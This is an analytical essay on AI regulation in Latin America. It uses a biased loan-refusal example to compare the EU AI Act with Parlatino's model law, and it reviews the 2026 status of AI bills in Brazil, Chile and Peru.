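Suppose a bank buys an AI system to assess loan applications, and the system rejects a market trader who would have repaid. It learned mostly from the records of salaried customers, so it treats irregular income as a warning sign.

Under the AI Act's high-risk rules, the software company would have to look for this kind of gap in its data, document the system's limits and complete a conformity assessment. The bank would have to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, put competent staff in charge of oversight and tell applicants about the system. These duties start on 2 December 2027. If the bank installs the system before then and nobody significantly changes its design, the duties may never apply to that system.

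Article 5 of the model law also requires both companies, as providers or users of AI, to take positive steps against algorithmic bias, but they choose which steps to take. The authority might have published a code of conduct on the subject under item 7.16, but the bank could ignore it.

After the refusal, a European applicant could demand an explanation from the bank under Article 86 of the AI Act. *EU AI Act Article 86*, agentliability-eu's guide for companies, points out that this right applies even if an employee made the final decision. Applicants probably cannot use it before December 2027 because it depends on the high-risk classification, even though the Omnibus did not postpone Article 86 itself. They can ask for human review under the GDPR and, from 20 November 2026, under the EU's new consumer credit rules. They would have to seek compensation under the GDPR or national law, because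 the AI Act provides none and the Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive in 2025.

The trader has a longer list of demands under the model law: the logic of the decision, human review, mediation or arbitration by a human being, full reparation and a fast court action. The bank could contest some of these. The fast court action in Article 9 is available only where no other judicial remedy is more suitable, and the bank could argue that an ordinary consumer claim is more suitable. Article 10 covers harm from AI used without consent or with poor information, so the bank would produce a signed consent form. The trader should therefore rely on the right to reparation in Article 5, which has no such condition.

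The trader's main difficulty would be proving that the refusal was wrong. A judge would want to see the training data, the test results and the record of the decision. The AI Act requires companies to create and keep much of this material, but the model law does not, so the evidence needed to use its generous remedies may not exist.

Neither text punishes a mistaken refusal itself. In the EU, the software company or the bank could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, but only if it had neglected its duties. Under the model law, the authority could find that the bank did too little about bias, but it would need another law to impose a fine.

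## Should Latin America import EU-style rules or adapt them?

Brazil, Chile and Peru have each adapted the AI Act's central idea, that companies should have more duties the more harm a system can do. Of the three, only Peru has rules in force. Chile's government wants to replace a European-style bill with something much lighter.

### The case for following the EU

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the spread of EU rules beyond Europe the "Brussels effect". It happens when companies apply EU rules everywhere because one product is cheaper to run than several, or when other legislatures copy the rules. Latin America already has an example of such copying in Brazil's 2018 data protection law, which follows the GDPR closely.

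Chile's previous government, under Gabriel Boric, did the same for AI. The main reason to do so is to protect rights, because bans and duties apply before anyone gets hurt. The duties also create records that someone refused a loan needs as evidence, but borrowers gain little if no official ever checks the bank.

Copying an EU law also gives a country more legal certainty, because it can use the guidance and judgments that build up around the original. For example, Brazil's data protection law follows the GDPR, so a Brazilian judge who is unsure what counts as an automated decision could read the SCHUFA ruling. Future judgments on the AI Act could similarly help countries that copy it. This benefit shrinks whenever the EU amends its law and the country doesn't update its copy.

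Market access is a weaker reason to import EU-style rules than it seems. The EU lets personal data flow freely to countries whose data protection laws it judges adequate, including Argentina and Uruguay, but the AI Act offers no similar reward for matching its rules. A Chilean company that sells a high-risk system in Europe will have to comply with the Act whatever Chilean law requires, and a company that sells only at home gains no customers by complying. Exporters would still save some work if one set of documents satisfied both Chilean and EU authorities.

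### The case for adapting the rules

The legislators who met in Montevideo in September 2023 declared that their societies were at different levels of AI development. They wanted solutions that drew on lessons from around the world but suited each country's needs. Parlatino reproduces their declaration at the start of the model law.

Weak regulators are the best reason to adapt the EU's rules rather than import them. The AI Act depends on the Commission's AI Office, European standards bodies and a network of outside assessors, and a country that copies the articles gets none of these. Parlatino's members range from Brazil, with more than 200 million people, to Aruba, with just over 100,000. A small EU country like Malta can leave supervision of the largest AI models to the AI Office, but Aruba would have no equivalent body to rely on because Parlatino has no enforcement powers.

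A small authority probably needs a short list of precise rules rather than vague ones. An official needs less expertise to enforce a ban on social scoring than to decide whether an algorithm is fair, and a duty to keep records moves work from the authority to the company.

Compliance costs raise a similar problem. A large bank can absorb an assessment costing tens of thousands of euros, but a start-up with three employees may not survive it. Legislators can give small firms more time or simpler forms, although a small firm's hiring software can harm an applicant as much as a large firm's can.

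Dependence on foreign technology is harder to address through legislation. An authority in Lima cannot easily inspect a developer in California, but it can require the local bank or ministry that uses the system to obtain the developer's documents. This would be easier if the developer had already prepared them to comply with the EU AI Act, so countries that adapt the Act still have an interest in its success.

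Unequal internet access is sometimes a reason to put other digital problems first, but it is a poor argument for weaker duties on banks. People without a connection still apply for loans and benefits, and software may assess their applications. They are also less able to find an online complaint form, which is a good argument for complaint offices and paper notices.

### Lighter rules, or one problem at a time

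Ximena Lincolao, science minister in José Antonio Kast's government, is the clearest opponent of the European approach in Chile. According to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026), Lincolao called the Boric bill "incongruent" and objected that it was based on European law centred on preventing risks and banning uses. The minister looks instead to the United States and Singapore, and wants to encourage investment and innovation.

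In October Lincolao was preparing a more flexible text without risk categories, to allow development, testing and experimentation at every level. Cooperativa reported in *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026) that the minister argued a country that only observes is a passenger. Lincolao also called the choice between innovation and safety false.

The case for a light approach has some merit, since a country with few AI developers may lose more by discouraging them than a rich country would. But *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno* (Corvalán, 2026) cites experts who warned that the government would have to cut bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected. Dropping risk categories makes that harder, because a law without them must either burden both spam filters and software used in parole decisions or require little of either. Parlatino's model law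 has no risk categories and mostly requires little. Singapore and the United States can also rely on experienced regulators and courts to apply general laws to AI, so the light approach may be least suited to countries with weak regulators.

Other legislators are dealing with AI one problem at a time. In July 2026, 128 Chilean deputies voted for a bill on deepfakes that recognises a "right to digital integrity" and sets requirements for platforms and content creators, according to Cooperativa's *Diputados aprobaron en general proyecto que regula la IA* (2026). In June, a Brazilian congressional committee approved a separate bill on consumers' rights. It covers transparency, human review of automated decisions, deletion of data and audits against discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026).

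Such bills are easier to explain and may pass sooner. They also leave gaps, since a consumer law may not help a job applicant or a prisoner seeking parole. Brazil's consumer bill overlaps so much with the country's general AI bill that Congress would need to reconcile the two if it passed both.

### Parlatino's declaration and Article 11

Parlatino supports adaptation, at least on who should make the rules. In its declaration of 4 July 2024, it called for national rules and regulatory sovereignty, but some of its other demands resemble European ones. It wanted developers to assess risks and reduce harmful effects at the design stage, and it wanted rules with the means to prevent, detect in time or suspend systems "whose dangers are considered unacceptable".

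The model law does not require such an assessment or expressly give its authority the power of suspension, although the education and science committee met to discuss the text on the day of the declaration.

The declaration calls for an international convention, which is compatible with sovereignty because states choose which treaties to join. Two months later, the Council of Europe opened such a treaty for signature, after negotiations that included Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay. That treaty could give countries some common ground without requiring them to copy the AI Act.

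Article 11 of the model law makes the preference for national choice a legal provision. It requires each country to make the administrative and legislative changes needed to meet the law's objectives, in line with its legal system and its socioeconomic, cultural, political and institutional circumstances. But the article does not advise countries on what to change. The model law gives Aruba and Brazil the same list of functions for the authority and does not indicate which ones a small country could postpone or give to an existing agency. UNESCO's readiness assessment would have helped countries make these decisions.

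### What is regional in the model law?

Neurorights are the model law's most distinctive regional feature. Parlatino had already prepared a separate model law on neurorights with Chile's parliament and its technical staff. While working on it, the drafters concluded that brain-computer interfaces and AI were the two main threats to mental privacy and freedom of thought. The AI model law partly grew out of that earlier work.

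Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American maker of brain-scanning headsets, to delete the brain data of former senator Guido Girardi. The model law's definition of AI comes from a talk by Girardi. The AI Act has no comparable right, though a recital mentions brain-machine interfaces as one possible means of manipulation.

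Parlatino's drafters made little use of this advantage. Article 5 of the model law recommends that "the model law" treat neurorights as fundamental, though the drafters probably meant the national law. A country that copied the sentence would only be recommending that neurorights be protected, when it needed to establish them as rights. The endnote for the passage cites a talk by a Costa Rican deputy, a psychology website and a web page of Iberdrola, a Spanish electricity company, but not Chile's constitution.

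The connectivity provisions are more regional in purpose than in origin. In the July declaration, legislators worried that biased data would entrench discrimination in societies already divided by social, economic and digital gaps. Article 5 includes a right to internet access regardless of location, income or disability, but this right comes from the Deusto declaration. Article 8 is closer to the region's concerns because it provides that AI rules will apply to everyone, whatever their location, schooling or income. No article makes anyone responsible for extending a network or opening a complaint office.

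Item 7.2 is a better example of adaptation. It requires governments to include AI legislation in national, sectoral and local development plans. That would let a ministry consider rural connections, teacher training and AI rules together, which the AI Act was never meant to do.

### Three national measures

| | Brazil: Bill 2338/2023 | Chile: AI bill | Peru: Law 31814 and its regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
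| Follows the EU | Bans and high-risk duties | Four risk levels, bans and high-risk duties | Bans and high-risk duties |
| Main changes | Payment for creators; data protection agency coordinates other regulators | Much lower maximum fine | Three risk classes; some different bans; deadlines by sector |
| Late 2026 | Passed by the Senate; Chamber vote postponed until after the October elections | Backed in principle by a Senate committee | In force; first private-sector deadline has passed |

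Peru has gone furthest. Law 31814, passed in 2023, sets general principles and puts a digital government secretariat in charge of supervision. CELE, the Buenos Aires centre that published the survey by González Mama and colleagues, points out that the detailed rules are in a 2025 decree. *Decreto Supremo que aprueba el Reglamento de la Ley Nº 31814* (Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros, 2025) describes the law in its full title as promoting AI for economic and social development. Peru has thus attached European-style controls to a law meant to encourage the technology.

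Hiperderecho (2025), a Peruvian digital rights group, says the decree sorts AI uses into three classes: prohibited, high-risk and, for everything else, acceptable. Developers of high-risk systems must keep records, ensure human oversight and adopt policies on security, privacy and transparency (DLA Piper, *Regulation governing the use of artificial intelligence in Peru*). Using AI to hire or dismiss people counts as high-risk, as it does in the EU.

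Peru's bans overlap with the EU's on manipulation and on real-time biometric identification in public places, though both allow such identification in exceptional cases. Peru also prohibits autonomous lethal capacity and mass surveillance without a legal basis, according to Osterling's *Nuevo marco legal para la IA en el Perú* (2025). These additions may have less effect than their wording suggests. The decree does not cover national defence or security, so the weapons ban probably does not apply to the armed forces. A government that wants mass surveillance could also try to pass a law authorising it.

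Peru's decree took effect on 22 January 2026, with deadlines spread over several years (Osterling, *Entró en vigencia el Reglamento sobre el uso de la Inteligencia Artificial*, 2026). The first private-sector deadline, 10 September 2026, covered health, education, justice, security, and economy and finance (Montezuma, *Tablero digital 2026*, 2026). Banks that use AI in lending now face closer control (Ramirez Huancayo, *Habrá más control a créditos bancarios que se otorguen con IA*, 2026). Peru's lenders faced their first deadline almost 15 months before the EU's credit-scoring duties are due to start.

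Enforcement is the obvious weakness of Peru's law. The agencies involved must pay for the work from their existing budgets, according to Andina's *Peru* (2025). A proposal in the Congreso de la República would make breaches of the law and its regulation punishable under each sector's own rules, which suggests that the present law lacks clear penalties. This is a sensible adaptation for banking, which already has a supervisor, but it would do less in sectors without one.

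Brazil's bill came from a commission of jurists, and the Senate passed it in December 2024. The Senate's version prohibits some uses and sets extra requirements for high-risk systems, including an assessment of their effects. The maximum fine is 50 million reais per breach or 2% of turnover in Brazil. The data protection agency would coordinate a system in which sector regulators keep authority over their own fields. This should cost less than building a new authority.

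The bill also goes beyond the copyright policy that the AI Act requires, because Brazil's senators voted to make developers pay for protected works used in training. In August 2026, Congress was still discussing payment for journalists and other creators, according to Senado Notícias' *Debate sobre IA discute regras sobre remuneração a produtores de conteúdo* (2026).

The Chamber of Deputies has been slower. In June its president, Hugo Motta, ruled out an immediate vote because the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still writing a report and the Chamber needed an agreement with the Senate, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026). Congress then postponed the vote until after the October elections. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal* (2026) notes that companies still had to meet the electoral court's strict AI rules.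 Ribeiro remained rapporteur in late August, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026). A search in early December found no report of a vote since then, but may have missed one. The Chamber can still change the Senate's text.

Chile's bill is the closest to the AI Act. CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley* (2026) reports that it has four risk levels (unacceptable, high, limited and no evident risk) and would prohibit social scoring, harmful manipulation and most real-time biometric recognition in public. A new authority would supervise companies, audit high-risk systems and impose fines of up to 20,000 UTM (roughly US$1.5 million), an inflation-linked Chilean unit. The maximum fine would hurt a local company but have little effect on a global one.

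The Senate's science committee approved the bill in principle around early November, after waiting for a replacement text from the government that had not arrived. The unanimous vote settled only that Chile should legislate on the subject, so it does not show that all five senators favour the European model. The committee set a provisional deadline of 4 December for amendments and expected the science ministry's text by then.

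The delay had causes inside the government. Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026) reported that the presidency's advisers and two ministries had raised technical, legal and fiscal objections to Lincolao's draft. One dispute was over a tax break that would let technology companies write off the whole cost of an investment at once, which suggests that light regulation can also cost the state money if it comes with investment incentives.

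### How the EU's delays affect the argument

Europe has postponed its high-risk duties, which weakens the case for copying them now. No country can yet learn from their enforcement, and most of the technical standards that would explain how to comply are missing. Peru's banks are already dealing with this problem. A Latin American legislature could reasonably pass the framework now and have the most technical duties take effect later.

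The delay does less to support Lincolao's position. The minister reportedly objects to prevention and prohibition as such, and that objection would apply equally if the EU had kept to its timetable. The EU has also kept its risk levels and added a prohibition in 2026. Of the AI Act's provisions, the bans have been in force longest and need the fewest standards and assessors, so they are the easiest to import.

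### Has any country used the model law?

It is unclear whether any national bill or law cites Parlatino's model law. Peru's law and the original Brazilian and Chilean bills could not have cited it, because they date from 2023, before Parlatino had written it. Peru's decree came nine months after Parlatino's vote and could have drawn on the model law, but the decree's risk classes must have come from elsewhere, since the model law has none. On neurorights, Chile influenced Parlatino rather than the reverse.

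A search for citations would miss some borrowing, because a deputy's staff can copy a list of rights without naming the source. Shared wording would be better evidence, though the 16 digital rights would prove little because anyone drafting a bill could take them directly from Deusto. A bill that repeated the unusual limits on reparation in Article 5 of Parlatino's model law would almost certainly have taken them from there.
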